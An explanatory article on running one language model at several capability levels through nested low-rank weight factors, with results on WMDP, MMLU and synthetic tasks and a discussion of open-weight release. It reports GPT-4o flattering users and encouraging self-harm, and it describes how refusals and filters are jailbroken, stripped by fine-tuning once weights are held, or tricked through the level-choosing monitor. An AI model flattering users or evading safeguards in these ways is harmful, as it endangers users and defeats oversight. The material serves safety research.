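# Controlling a language model's capability at inference, and what happens when its weights are released

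## Capability, output controls and access to weights

Inference-time capability control is a set of methods for running one trained language model at several levels of ability. For each request, the provider picks a setting that fixes how much of the model is used to produce the answer. An ordinary customer might get a reduced version and a vetted laboratory the complete one, from the same weights on the same servers. Most of this work appeared between September 2025 and September 2026, on models far smaller than commercial systems. It assumes that the provider keeps control of the weights. Once a developer publishes them or a thief copies them, anyone with a copy can choose the setting. Some researchers have begun looking for ways to keep part of the capability out of reach even then.

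### Weights and the forward pass

Training sets a language model's weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, arranged in tables called matrices. To answer a prompt, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in large models. It then passes these vectors through one matrix after another until it has a probability for every token that could come next. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes. Using a trained model in this way is called inference.

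Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For each token, attention computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and mixes in information from the relevant ones. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix to lengthen it, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. Both parts consist mostly of weight matrices, so a method that limits what a matrix can do could apply to either.

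### Rank and singular value decomposition

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx, which is always a weighted sum of W's columns. If many columns are weighted sums of a few others, the outputs fill only a small part of the output space. The rank of W is the number of independent directions its outputs span. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have any rank up to 4,096. If its rank is 100, every output is a weighted sum of the same 100 directions.

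Low-rank factorisation writes W, exactly or approximately, as a product BA of two thinner matrices. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B builds the output from r directions, so the product cannot have a rank above r. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, factors with r = 512 also take less space, holding about 4.2 million numbers instead of the original 16.8 million.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to find such factors and put them in order. It splits any matrix into a sum

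W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each term is a rank-one matrix that multiplies the input's component along the direction v by the singular value σ and outputs the result along the direction u. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2. Its larger term is the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and its smaller term has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input (1, 0), the full matrix gives (3, 1) and the larger term alone gives (2, 2). Dropping the smaller term leaves the output about the same size but removes the difference between its two entries.

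Keeping the k largest terms gives the rank-k matrix closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. This doesn't guarantee anything about what the model knows, because SVD sorts terms by how strongly they act, regardless of subject. A small term might matter a great deal for one subject, or for none. Cutting the smallest terms is therefore a natural way to make a model generally weaker, but withholding a chosen subject takes further training or measurement to find out which terms that subject depends on.

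### Controls on outputs and controls on computation

Most safeguards on commercial models control the model's output. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Filters are separate programs that read the prompt or the reply and block it if it looks dangerous. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm AE Studio in collaboration with the AI developer Anthropic, describes both as behavioural layers on top of knowledge the model still has. Users can jailbreak these safeguards by finding wordings that get past them, and developers have to retune them for every release.

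Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, extend this complaint to nearly every method in use. They cover training methods (including the removal of harmful text from training data), output controls, and activation steering, which pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction during the forward pass. They argue that the weights still encode the relevant computations after any of these, and that some prompt or enough repeated sampling may trigger them. The argument is strong for refusals and filters but weaker for data removal, since a model that was never trained on a body of text may have learned little about its subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite studies in which filtering the training data significantly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, along with one attempt,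 on OpenAI's gpt-oss, that was ineffective.

A control on computation changes which calculations the forward pass can carry out. Rauba and colleagues define it through a setting they call "privilege", referred to here as a level. At a higher level, the model can still carry out every internal computation available at a lower one, and at the full level it has its complete capability. Their method sets the level by limiting the rank of selected weight matrices.

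If a user rephrases a forbidden question twenty times, a filter has to catch every version, because the model behind it runs at full capability each time. At a reduced level, no rewording can restore the directions removed from the model's weight matrices. Rewording might still mislead the system into choosing too high a level, since in Rauba and colleagues' scheme a monitor reads the request, an allocator picks a level and an enforcer applies it. By definition, a reduced level shrinks the set of possible computations, but experiments are needed to determine whether the smaller set still contains the one that produces the dangerous answer.

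Rauba and colleagues set four requirements for a usable control:

- The provider can set the level precisely and undo it.
- The level really restricts what the model can compute internally.
- Usefulness changes with the level in a stable way, so that a provider can plan around it.
- Different tasks respond differently, so that a restriction need not damage everything equally.

The last requirement is probably the hardest to meet, and it matters most for safety. A provider who wants to withhold a model's knowledge of virology gains little from a setting that reduces its ability to do arithmetic at the same rate.

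### Why different users might get different levels

The principle of least privilege, which comes from computer security, is to give each user or program only the access its task requires. A payroll clerk's account can open salary records but cannot install software, which limits the damage an intruder can do with it. Rauba and colleagues point out that language models almost never work this way. One API (the interface through which customers' software sends prompts) gives everyone access to the same model, running on the same weights. They say that over a billion people use language models, and argue that a small risk in each conversation adds up quickly at that scale.

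Withholding a subject from everybody also denies it to people who need it. Roland and colleagues give the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that gets advanced virology while all other users do not, with general performance the same for both. Providers can already restrict some models to approved customers. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to the article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Roland and colleagues note that such tiering applies to whole models and whole accounts, so a user gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker in every area. Training a separate model for every kind of customer would avoid the problem, but it costs too much for the largest models, which is why there is interest in getting many models out of one set of weights.

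### Query access and weight access

Everything above assumes that users have only query access, meaning they can send prompts and see outputs. Someone with weight access has the weights themselves and can run, inspect and change them. Developers grant this access deliberately when they publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The training data and code typically stay private, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains.

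Someone who holds a model's weights can remove safeguards in ways a customer cannot. The easiest to remove are external filters, which the holder can simply not run. Removing refusals trained into the weights takes a little more effort, and is usually done by fine-tuning, a further round of training on a comparatively small amount of data. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make this sufficiently difficult. On that view, the useful measure of a protected model is how much data, computing time and skill it takes to recover what the safeguards suppress.

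Testing an open-weight model with prompts shows little about whether its safeguards will hold once people have the weights. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and found it potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It added that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards regardless.

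Anyone who holds the weights can also read the model's internal state at every layer. A provider can monitor its API for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot monitor private copies. A developer also cannot take back a release. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an April update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

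The two kinds of access partly overlap. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights, and researchers have broken safeguards that way too. Having the weights also doesn't guarantee being able to run the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight top-end Nvidia processors. Few individuals could run it, though a well-funded group could.

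Developers accept the loss of control because weight access has benefits. Organisations can keep private data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, and outside researchers can study it. Casper and colleagues mention the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1. Some developers now treat releasing a model's weights as a separate decision from launching it. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

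Someone who steals a model's weights from a provider's servers can do everything with them that a person who downloads published weights can. The thief is in some ways better placed, because the stolen files may not have been through the selection and hardening that a developer can do before publishing. If the model has adjustable capability levels, the servers are likely to hold the full version. A company that never intends to publish its weights therefore still has reason to consider what capabilities someone could get from them.

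The stakes of releasing weights depend partly on how capable the released models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch, looked at cyber capability alone. It found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on that measure, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cyber gap as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

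### Measuring what a model has lost

Researchers usually use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to test whether a model withholds dangerous knowledge. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). They test knowledge that could help someone towards a weapon, but a good score does not mean that a model could guide anyone through building one. The common test of general knowledge is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The aim is a large drop in the WMDP score (suppression) with little or no drop in the MMLU score (collateral loss). The two tests overlap somewhat because MMLU includes virology and computer security, so a small drop on MMLU may be part of the intended effect.

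Questions on both tests have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. A model that falls from 60% to 40% has therefore lost 20 of its 35 points above chance, more than half of the capability the test could detect. Scores on small question sets are also noisy. On the 408 chemistry questions, a guesser would score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of attempts. A score far below 25% is a warning sign that the model still has information about which answers are right, because it would need that information to avoid them so consistently.

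Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. To compute it, researchers take the probability the model gave each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms, and raise e to that average. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. The measure does not depend on the model's ability to handle a question format, so it is a good check for general damage. It is a poor guide to any single subject, because knowledge of a few specialised facts hardly affects an average over ordinary text.

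A model may score at chance on WMDP because the information is gone, because the model is too damaged to answer in the required format, or because the information is still in the model but does not show in its output, which is called masking. A linear probe helps to tell these apart. Researchers record the model's internal vectors as it processes each question, train a simple classifier to read the correct option from them, and then test the classifier on questions it has not seen. If the model's own answers score 25% and the probe scores 50%, the setting has masked the information. A probe score at chance is weaker evidence that the information is gone, since it may be stored in a form that a simple classifier cannot read and that fine-tuning could still bring back.

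## Nested low-rank factors: how one set of weights holds many models

The factors that set the level in Rauba and colleagues' access-control scheme come from earlier work on saving computation. *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Sub-Space Networks for Large Language Models* (Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a design called a Nested Subspace Network. It was meant to let a single network use little computation for an easy question, or on a phone with a low battery, and run at full strength for a medical diagnosis.

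### One pair of factors, many ranks

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector, the bias. Rauba and van der Schaar replace W with two factors: A, which has R rows, and B, which has R columns. R is the maximum rank. If a₁, a₂, … are the rows of A and b₁, b₂, … are the columns of B, the layer's matrix at level r is

W(r) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ.

The product of each column and its paired row is a rank-one matrix. The row turns the input into one number, and the layer multiplies the column by that number and adds the result to its output. To run at level r, the software uses the first r pairs and skips the others. This leaves the stored weights unchanged, so the software can switch levels between requests.

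Take a layer with three inputs, two outputs and R = 2. The rows of A are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and the columns of B are (1, 0) and (1, 1). For the input (1, 3, 0), the first row gives 2×1 + 0×3 + 1×0 = 2, and the second gives 3. At rank 1 the output is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). At rank 2 the layer adds 3 × (1, 1), giving (5, 3). The second entry of the rank-1 output is always zero, so no input can make the layer produce (5, 3) at rank 1.

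The design's central property is that every output a layer can produce at rank r is also possible at rank r + 1. In the example, the rank-1 outputs are the multiples of (1, 0), which form a line, and the rank-2 outputs cover the whole plane containing it. This nesting is certain if A has full row rank at every level, meaning none of its first r rows is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the second row were also (2, 0, 1). Both rows would give the same number for every input, so the rank-2 layer could produce only multiples of (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). The rank-1 outputs would lie on a different line, so the nesting would fail. Rauba and van der Schaar expect this to be extremely rare in practice. When they compared trained layers at many pairs of ranks, the lower-rank output space lay entirely or almost entirely inside the higher-rank one.

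Because the levels are nested, a rank-2 layer could reproduce the rank-1 layer if its second pair of factors were zero. After training that pair is not zero, so the two levels give different answers to the same input, and a higher level can get a question wrong that a lower level gets right. Whether accuracy rises with the level depends on the training.

The layer's input and output stay the same length at every level. Only how many numbers pass from A to B changes, and no other part of the network depends on that. An engineer can therefore put the factors into an existing transformer without changing its attention, its other layers or the rescaling of vectors between layers.

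### When a lower rank saves computation

Running r pairs takes r × (d_in + d_out) multiplications, where d_in and d_out are the lengths of the input and output. The original matrix takes d_in × d_out. The two costs are equal at the break-even rank,

r = (d_in × d_out) / (d_in + d_out),

and the factors are cheaper only below it.

Rauba and van der Schaar ran their main language experiment on Pythia-2.8B, an open-weight language model. Its internal vectors have 2,560 entries, which its MLP expands to 10,240, so each MLP matrix holds 26.2 million numbers. Factoring such a matrix reduces the number of multiplications only below rank 2,048. At rank 1,024, the highest in their analysis of this model's factors, the factors need 13.1 million multiplications per token, half as many as the original matrix. At rank 2,560, the highest the matrix can have, they would need 32.8 million, a quarter more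 than the original.

*FlexRank* (Zaccone, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2026), a closely related method, avoids this penalty. Many different pairs of factors have the same product. For each rank r, FlexRank chooses a pair in which an r-by-r block of one factor is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), which the software needn't store or multiply. That leaves r × (d_in + d_out − r) weights, fewer than in the original matrix at every rank below the maximum. For the Pythia matrix at rank 2,048, this would save 16%. The conversion is different for each rank, so it suits a model that stays at one level better than one that switches between requests. A provider who cares more about restricting access than about saving computation could instead run the unconverted factors above the break-even rank.

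### Why cutting a finished model fails

Factoring a finished model's matrices and dropping the last pairs would be simpler, but a version of this did poorly in a test by Rauba and van der Schaar. They trained a small classifier at rank 64 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and then cut it to lower ranks. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier at every rank from 1 to 64. At low ranks, the cut model was much less accurate than the separate ones.

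They made the cuts with the pairs in the order training had left them, and nothing in ordinary training makes that order useful, because the training loss depends only on the full product BA. Swapping the two pairs in the example above leaves the rank-2 output at (5, 3) but changes the rank-1 output from (2, 0) to (3, 3). Zaccone and colleagues prove that, for a model consisting of a single matrix, only a vanishingly small share of the factorisations that give the best full-rank model also give the best model at a chosen lower rank. Training at full rank alone would therefore have zero probability of finding one.

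SVD sorts a matrix's terms by size, which would fix the problem for a single matrix but doesn't help enough in a deep network. Zaccone and colleagues tried plain SVD on several Llama models, along with a variant of SVD that fits the factors to the inputs each layer receives. Accuracy dropped sharply once they had removed 20% of the parameters.

They used GPT-2, a small older model, to look for the cause. Fitting the factors on more than 128 samples brought no visible gain, so imprecise fitting of individual layers was not the main problem. They then trained each layer separately, to let it adjust to the non-linear function that follows it, but performance was still poor. Only training all the layers together repaired the model. An error in an early layer changes the input to all the later ones, and SVD cannot correct for this because it treats each matrix in isolation.

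Training every subset of pairs doesn't work either. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) from the section on SVD has a larger term with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). If each of the two pairs must work alone, training pulls both towards that larger term, but two copies of it add up to a matrix of all fours. Nested training avoids this conflict because only the first pair runs alone, so it can learn the larger term while the second learns the difference.

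Zaccone and colleagues prove that, for a single matrix, nested training reaches the best possible result at every rank. They have no such proof for deep networks, but they tested a small one with four layers and ten possible ranks per layer. They trained all 10,000 rank combinations separately to recognise handwritten digits, and one shared set of nested weights matched the best of these models across the range of sizes.

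### The training procedure

Rauba and van der Schaar train the factors as follows:

1. Factor each chosen matrix by SVD and keep the R largest terms. Each singular value σ goes half to each side, as a factor of √σ in the column and √σ in the row.
2. Draw a small batch of training examples and pick a rank r below the maximum at random.
3. Run the batch at the full level and compute the loss. The loss here is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
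4. Run the same batch at rank r and compute its loss.
5. Weight the two losses, add them, and adjust A, B and the weighting so as to reduce the total. Then return to step 2 with a new batch.

Starting from the SVD preserves most of what the model learned in its original training, which random factors would discard. If R is smaller than the rank of the original matrix, some of that learning is lost before the new training begins. In Pythia, the starting factors keep 1,024 of up to 2,560 terms per matrix. The full level therefore gives the full capability of the adapted model, which may differ from that of the original.

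The order of the pairs matters because, in step 5, the first r pairs receive corrections from both runs, while the rest receive them only from the run at the full level. Pair 1 is used at every rank, so training pushes it to be useful without the others. Pair 1,000 is used only alongside the 999 before it, so it can specialise in what they leave out.

One step takes at most about twice the compute of an ordinary training step, since each batch goes through the network twice at ranks up to break-even, but a single training run gives the developer a model at every rank. The published procedure picks r uniformly, but Rauba and van der Schaar report substantially better results with a curriculum, a schedule that changes which ranks are picked as training proceeds.

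### How the two losses are weighted

A model at low rank makes more mistakes, so its loss is larger, and in a plain sum it would tend to dominate the training. Rauba and van der Schaar borrow a remedy from research on training one network for several tasks. They give each rank an adjustable number s and, for each of the two runs, minimise

e^(−s) × L + s,

where L is the loss at that rank. The weight on the loss is e^(−s), which is always positive. Without the added s, the optimiser could make the total small by raising s until the weight was close to zero.

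We find the best weight by holding L fixed and differentiating with respect to s. The slope is 1 − e^(−s) × L, which is zero when e^(−s) = 1/L. The second derivative, e^(−s) × L, is positive, so this is a minimum and the best weight is 1/L.

Suppose the loss is 2 at the full level and 4 at the lower rank. The weights are then 1/2 and 1/4, so both weighted losses equal 1. In a plain sum, cutting a loss by 10% would lower the total by 0.2 at the full level and by 0.4 at the lower rank, so training would favour the lower rank. With the weights, a 10% cut lowers the total by 0.1 at either level. At the best s the expression equals 1 + ln L, so the procedure in effect minimises the sum of the logarithms of the losses and rewards proportional improvement. This holds only roughly during training, because s moves in small steps and lags behind the loss.

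Rauba and van der Schaar describe s as a learned uncertainty. The name comes from regression, where s is the logarithm of the noise variance. For classification, they say the formula is only a stand-in. They found that s was lower at higher ranks and interpret it as a sign of how much each rank can express. At the optimum s equals ln L, so it adds little information beyond the losses themselves.

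### Results with one and two ranks

Rauba and van der Schaar compared several versions of the procedure on CIFAR-10 to find out which parts matter. A ready-made image network turned each picture into 512 numbers, and they trained only a small classifier on top. They measured accuracy at the maximum rank, average accuracy over the lower ranks in the training set-up, and average accuracy over ranks outside it.

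| Training | Maximum rank | Lower ranks in the set-up | Ranks outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank only | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Full rank only, with the rows of A pushed to be perpendicular | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Full rank and one lower rank | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a penalty when the two ranks' outputs differ | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Adding the lower rank to training raised average accuracy there from 0.48 to 0.79 without lowering it at the maximum rank. Making the rows of A perpendicular made the lower ranks slightly worse, and training the lower rank to copy the full model's outputs also hurt performance. The last two columns average over different ranks, so the 0.81 does not mean that untrained ranks do better than trained ones. The paper gives the third row's loss as a plain sum of the two losses and reports no version that differs only in using learned weights.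 The experiment therefore supports training at two ranks but does not show how much the learned weights add.

Rauba and van der Schaar then adapted four language models with between 0.5 and 2.8 billion weights: Pythia-2.8B, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2-0.5B. They factored the MLP matrices but not the attention matrices. They tested Pythia on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. Accuracy fell steadily as they lowered the rank, and halving the computation lowered it by about 5 percentage points.

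They don't state what the half is measured against. If it is the original MLP, rank 1,024 would already reach half with every pair in use. If it is the adapted model at rank 1,024, the result refers to rank 512, because halving the rank halves the factors' parameters and compute. The second result would be more impressive, since half of the trained pairs would be idle.

Choosing among three answers after fine-tuning is also fairly easy. Zaccone and colleagues tested code writing with Llama-3.2-3B, after nested training and some further fine-tuning at each size. The model scored 33.8% with all its parameters, 22.6% with 80% of them and 6.7% with 60%. Sharing weights probably doesn't cause such losses. When they trained ten sizes of a smaller Llama model separately, from the same starting point and with a tenth of the training budget each, the shared weights did slightly better on average than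 the separate models.

Zaccone and colleagues treat Nested Subspace Networks as concurrent work and claim that their own method has a better decomposition and chooses ranks better. The claim is plausible, but they don't report a direct comparison that would test it.

### Accuracy between the trained ranks

A provider might want to use a rank that never came up in training. Rauba and van der Schaar argue that performance there should be close to performance at neighbouring ranks. They assume that training leaves the pairs in order of size, so that no row of A is longer than the rows before it and no column of B is longer than the columns before it. (The length of a vector, written ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) They call this energy decay. They then give a limit on how far the expected loss E can move between a rank p and a higher rank q:

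|E(q) − E(p)| ≤ C × (the sum of ‖bᵢ‖ × ‖aᵢ‖ over all pairs i from p + 1 to q).

C is the average length of the input times a constant that limits how quickly the loss can change with the output. The bound holds because moving up one rank adds bᵢaᵢx to the output, a vector of length at most ‖bᵢ‖ × ‖aᵢ‖ × ‖x‖. Summing these lengths over the added pairs limits the total change in the output, and multiplying by the constant limits the change in loss.

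The proof in the paper's appendix covers one linear layer whose output goes straight into the loss. In Pythia, the level changes in 64 MLP matrices at once, with attention and non-linear functions between them, so a change in an early layer also changes the input to every later one. A limit for the whole network would have to account for how these changes build up, and the proof does not cover this. The proof also does not use the energy-decay assumption. The inequality is true for any factors in any order, and decay adds only that later pairs have smaller limits than earlier ones.

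Even for one layer, the limit is very loose. In one matrix of the language model studied, the length of the rows of A falls from 3.92 for the first pair to 1.30 for the 1,024th. If the columns of B have about the same lengths, as they do at the SVD initialization, the sum from rank 512 to rank 1,024 is more than 860, before multiplying by C. By comparison, a model that guesses at random among three answers has a loss of 1.1. The formula therefore cannot rule out a collapse between two trained ranks. The evidence for smooth levels comes from measurement, such as the CIFAR-10 experiment, where accuracy rose steadily across untrained ranks.

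Energy decay itself seems to hold well. Rauba and van der Schaar found at most about 1% of neighbouring pairs out of order. They credit this to their design and training, because the rows and columns of an ordinary unfactored model show no such order. That comparison is weak evidence, because SVD sorts the factored model's pairs by size before training starts, and the rows of an ordinary matrix are never sorted. A factored model with the same SVD start, trained only at the full level, would have been a better test of what the two-rank training contributes.

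### Other nested designs

Engineers nested models inside one another well before this work, usually by narrowing layers instead of lowering their rank. Slimmable networks, developed for image recognition, use only the first part of each layer's channels, the separate features it computes. The original version offered a few preset widths. The later universally slimmable network works across a continuous range of widths, but Rauba and van der Schaar note that it needs separate normalisation statistics for each width. That makes it hard to add to a large model after training.

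DyLoRA is closer to their method because it also varies rank. It builds on LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original matrix and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. DyLoRA trains the added matrix to work at many ranks. The original matrix always runs in full, though, so lowering the rank can remove only what fine-tuning added. A provider could use DyLoRA to withhold a skill taught through the added matrix, but not knowledge from the model's original training.

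In *MatFormer*, Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023) nested the MLP of each transformer block. The MLP expands its input into a longer vector, whose entries are its neurons, and a smaller model uses only the neurons at the start of that vector. They trained four widths, using an eighth, a quarter, half or all of the neurons, and picked one at random for each training step. At the smallest width, the MLP has half as many neurons as the model's vectors have entries, so narrowing it this much also limits its rank, and its output can span at most half of the available directions.

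After training, an engineer can choose a different MLP width for each layer. Four widths and 20 layers give about a trillion combinations. Devvrit and colleagues never trained these mixed models, but found that their accuracy was in line with their size. The best ones changed width gradually from layer to layer. A language model with 850 million weights contained usable models with as few as 582 million. The range is modest because narrowing the MLP leaves the rest of the network at full size.

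In *Flextron*, Cai, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) convert a trained language model into a nested one and extend the nesting to attention. They also train a router that picks the size of each part according to the input and a target for compute or speed. Training the router directly was difficult, so they first trained another model to predict the language model's loss from the router's choices, then used those predictions to improve the router. The router plays much the same role as the allocator in Rauba and colleagues' scheme, but it takes compute into account and ignores who sent the request.

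In June 2025 Google released Gemma 3n, an open-weight model for phones and laptops that uses the nested MatFormer design (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, *Introducing Gemma 3n*, 2025). Google trained a smaller version, E2B, inside the larger E4B. The names refer to about 2 and 4 billion "effective" weights, those that must sit in fast memory, out of totals of 5 and 8 billion. Developers can download either version, or extract models of intermediate sizes by setting the MLP width of each layer between 8,192 and 16,384 and skipping some layers.

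Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* says the design can activate part of the weights for each request. Sanseviero and Ballantyne wrote at launch that the released software could not switch between the two sizes on the fly, but that this might be possible in the future. The two statements are consistent if the overview describes what the architecture permits. Anyone who downloads E4B has both models and can choose which to run, so the nesting saves memory and time but does not restrict which model they use. Google DeepMind's model card for the newer Gemma 4 again lists an E2B and an E4B. It attributes the small effective sizes to a way of storing embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors) and does not mention MatFormer, so it is unclear whether E4B still contains E2B.

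Among the designs that can start from an already trained language model and reduce everything its adapted layers do, rank allows the finest adjustments. Rank is a whole number, so it can't be adjusted continuously, but a matrix with 1,024 pairs has 1,024 settings.

| Design | What changes with the level | Levels available | Can start from a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested Subspace Networks | Rank of the factored matrices | Smooth: every rank up to the maximum | Yes |
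| FlexRank | Rank, set for each matrix | Many sizes, with ranks chosen to suit each | Yes |
| Slimmable networks | Channels per layer | A few preset widths | No |
| Universally slimmable networks | Channels per layer | Smooth | No |
| DyLoRA | Rank of the added matrix only | Smooth, but never below the original model | Yes |
| MatFormer | MLP neurons | Four trained widths, and many mixtures across layers | No |
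| Flextron | MLP neurons and attention heads | Separate sizes, chosen by a router | Yes |
| Gemma 3n | MLP neurons and number of layers | Two released sizes, and custom sizes between them | No, nested during its own training |

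## How performance falls with rank, and how a level is chosen

Nested training produces a single set of weights that contains models at several levels of capability. To use these levels for access control, a provider has to know how much capability each lower level loses and have a rule for choosing each request's level. Rauba and colleagues tested both on three small language models.

### Monitor, allocator and enforcer

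The design has three parts. The monitor turns a request x into signals s(x), which could include the prompt, the user's role or location, or past behaviour online. The allocator is a rule φ that turns the signals into a level g. The enforcer then runs the forward pass with only the first g pairs of factors in every adjusted matrix. Because the parts are separate, a provider can change which level each user gets by editing the allocator, without changing the weights.

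In the experiments, the monitor passes on the prompt and nothing else, so the allocator has no information about who is asking. Its task is to

minimise the average of g(x), subject to: average score ≥ u₀.

Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1. On a task with one right answer, the score is either 1 or 0, so the average score is the accuracy, and u₀ is the accuracy the provider requires.

Suppose 80 of every 100 requests are easy enough for rank 56 and the other 20 need rank 896. A provider who must use one of these ranks for every request has to choose 896 to get above 80% accuracy. An allocator that can recognise hard requests reaches 90% by running ten of them at rank 896 and all other requests at rank 56, which gives an average rank of 140.

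The other ten hard requests fail, and the formula doesn't account for who made them. It also applies the same penalty to each unit of rank whatever the subject, so a virology question and a spelling puzzle at rank 896 get the same penalty. Rauba and colleagues chose not to define a penalty for each level, though they note that work on least privilege outside language models often does.

### Hard items fail first

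For the tests they wrote three synthetic tasks. Each prompt makes a claim and the model has to judge it true or false:

- **Balanced brackets:** whether every bracket in a sequence closes in the right order. The easiest items are as short as "[]", and the hardest have about two dozen brackets of three kinds.
- **Length comparison:** whether one string of letters is longer than another.
- **Substring search:** whether a string contains a given pattern, as "eabade" contains "aba".

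Difficulty runs from 1 to 10 and controls the depth of nesting and the length of the strings. Rauba and colleagues used nested factors to train three open-weight models on these tasks: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have roughly 0.5 to 1 billion weights. At the full level, all three models got at least 99% of items right on every task.

As the rank fell, accuracy on hard items dropped sharply, while accuracy on easy items stayed close to perfect even at low ranks. The pattern was similar across the three models. An allocator is useful because of this difference; if a lower rank reduced accuracy equally on every item, there would be no reason to treat requests differently.

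It also means that a level has no fixed accuracy. A rank that keeps 90% accuracy on a provider's requests from last month might do much worse for a new customer whose questions are harder.

### The same rank in different models

The lowest rank tested was one sixteenth of the full rank, or about 6%. That is 56 of 896 directions in Qwen and 128 of 2,048 in Pythia and Llama. The table shows how much of its full-level accuracy each model kept at that rank.

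| Model | Balanced brackets | Length comparison | Substring search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93% | 72% | 78% |
| Pythia-1B | 88% | 97% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99% | 96% | 97% |

On substring search, Qwen kept 78% and Llama 97%. The gap is wider when measured from chance, which is 50% if the two answers are equally common. By that measure, Qwen at this rank had a little over half of the ability the test can detect, and Llama had about 94%.

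Qwen is a smaller model with fewer directions left, which might explain some of the difference. Pythia and Llama make a cleaner comparison, since both ran at rank 128 out of 2,048, and Pythia did no better than Qwen on this task. The order of the tasks also changes between models, with length comparison declining most in Qwen and least in Pythia. A provider therefore can't use results from one model to predict how much a given rank will reduce another model's performance, or even which tasks it will affect most.

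Rauba and colleagues suggest that some architectures tolerate low rank better than others. That may be right, but the three models also differ in their original training, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of architecture and training.

They concede in an appendix that there is no reason to expect a single rank to correspond to a particular capability, and they call privilege an operational proxy. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026), a follow-up that gives different users different settings, repeats this caveat about its own levels.

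### Why a low rank can leave so much ability

A figure like 6% applies only to the matrices that the provider adjusts, and the rest of the network runs as before. In a transformer, each block also adds its output to the vector it received, so information can bypass a weakened matrix.

Training also narrows the gap between levels. It minimises the loss at lower ranks too, so the model learns to do as much as it can at those ranks of whatever is in the training data. This suits a phone that has to save power, but it is awkward for access control, where the provider wants to rely on that gap. Llama at 6% of its rank, for example, works very well as a compressed model, so lowering the rank that far is a weak restriction.

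The same thing happened with ordinary text. Rauba and colleagues trained nested MLP factors for Qwen and Llama on MiniPile, a general text collection, and measured perplexity at many ranks. Perplexity stayed close to the full-level value until the lowest ranks, while the performance of factors taken directly from SVD collapsed at much higher ranks. This meets their requirement of a stable control, but it also shows that a provider could cut the rank substantially and leave most of the model's general language ability intact.

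Two settings with the same average rank can have quite different effects, because the effect also depends on which matrices lose rank. Each MLP in Qwen and Llama contains three matrices. The up and gate projections lengthen the token's vector, and the down projection shortens it again. Reducing the rank of the down projections usually lowered MMLU scores the most, while reducing the rank of the gate projections lowered them comparatively little.

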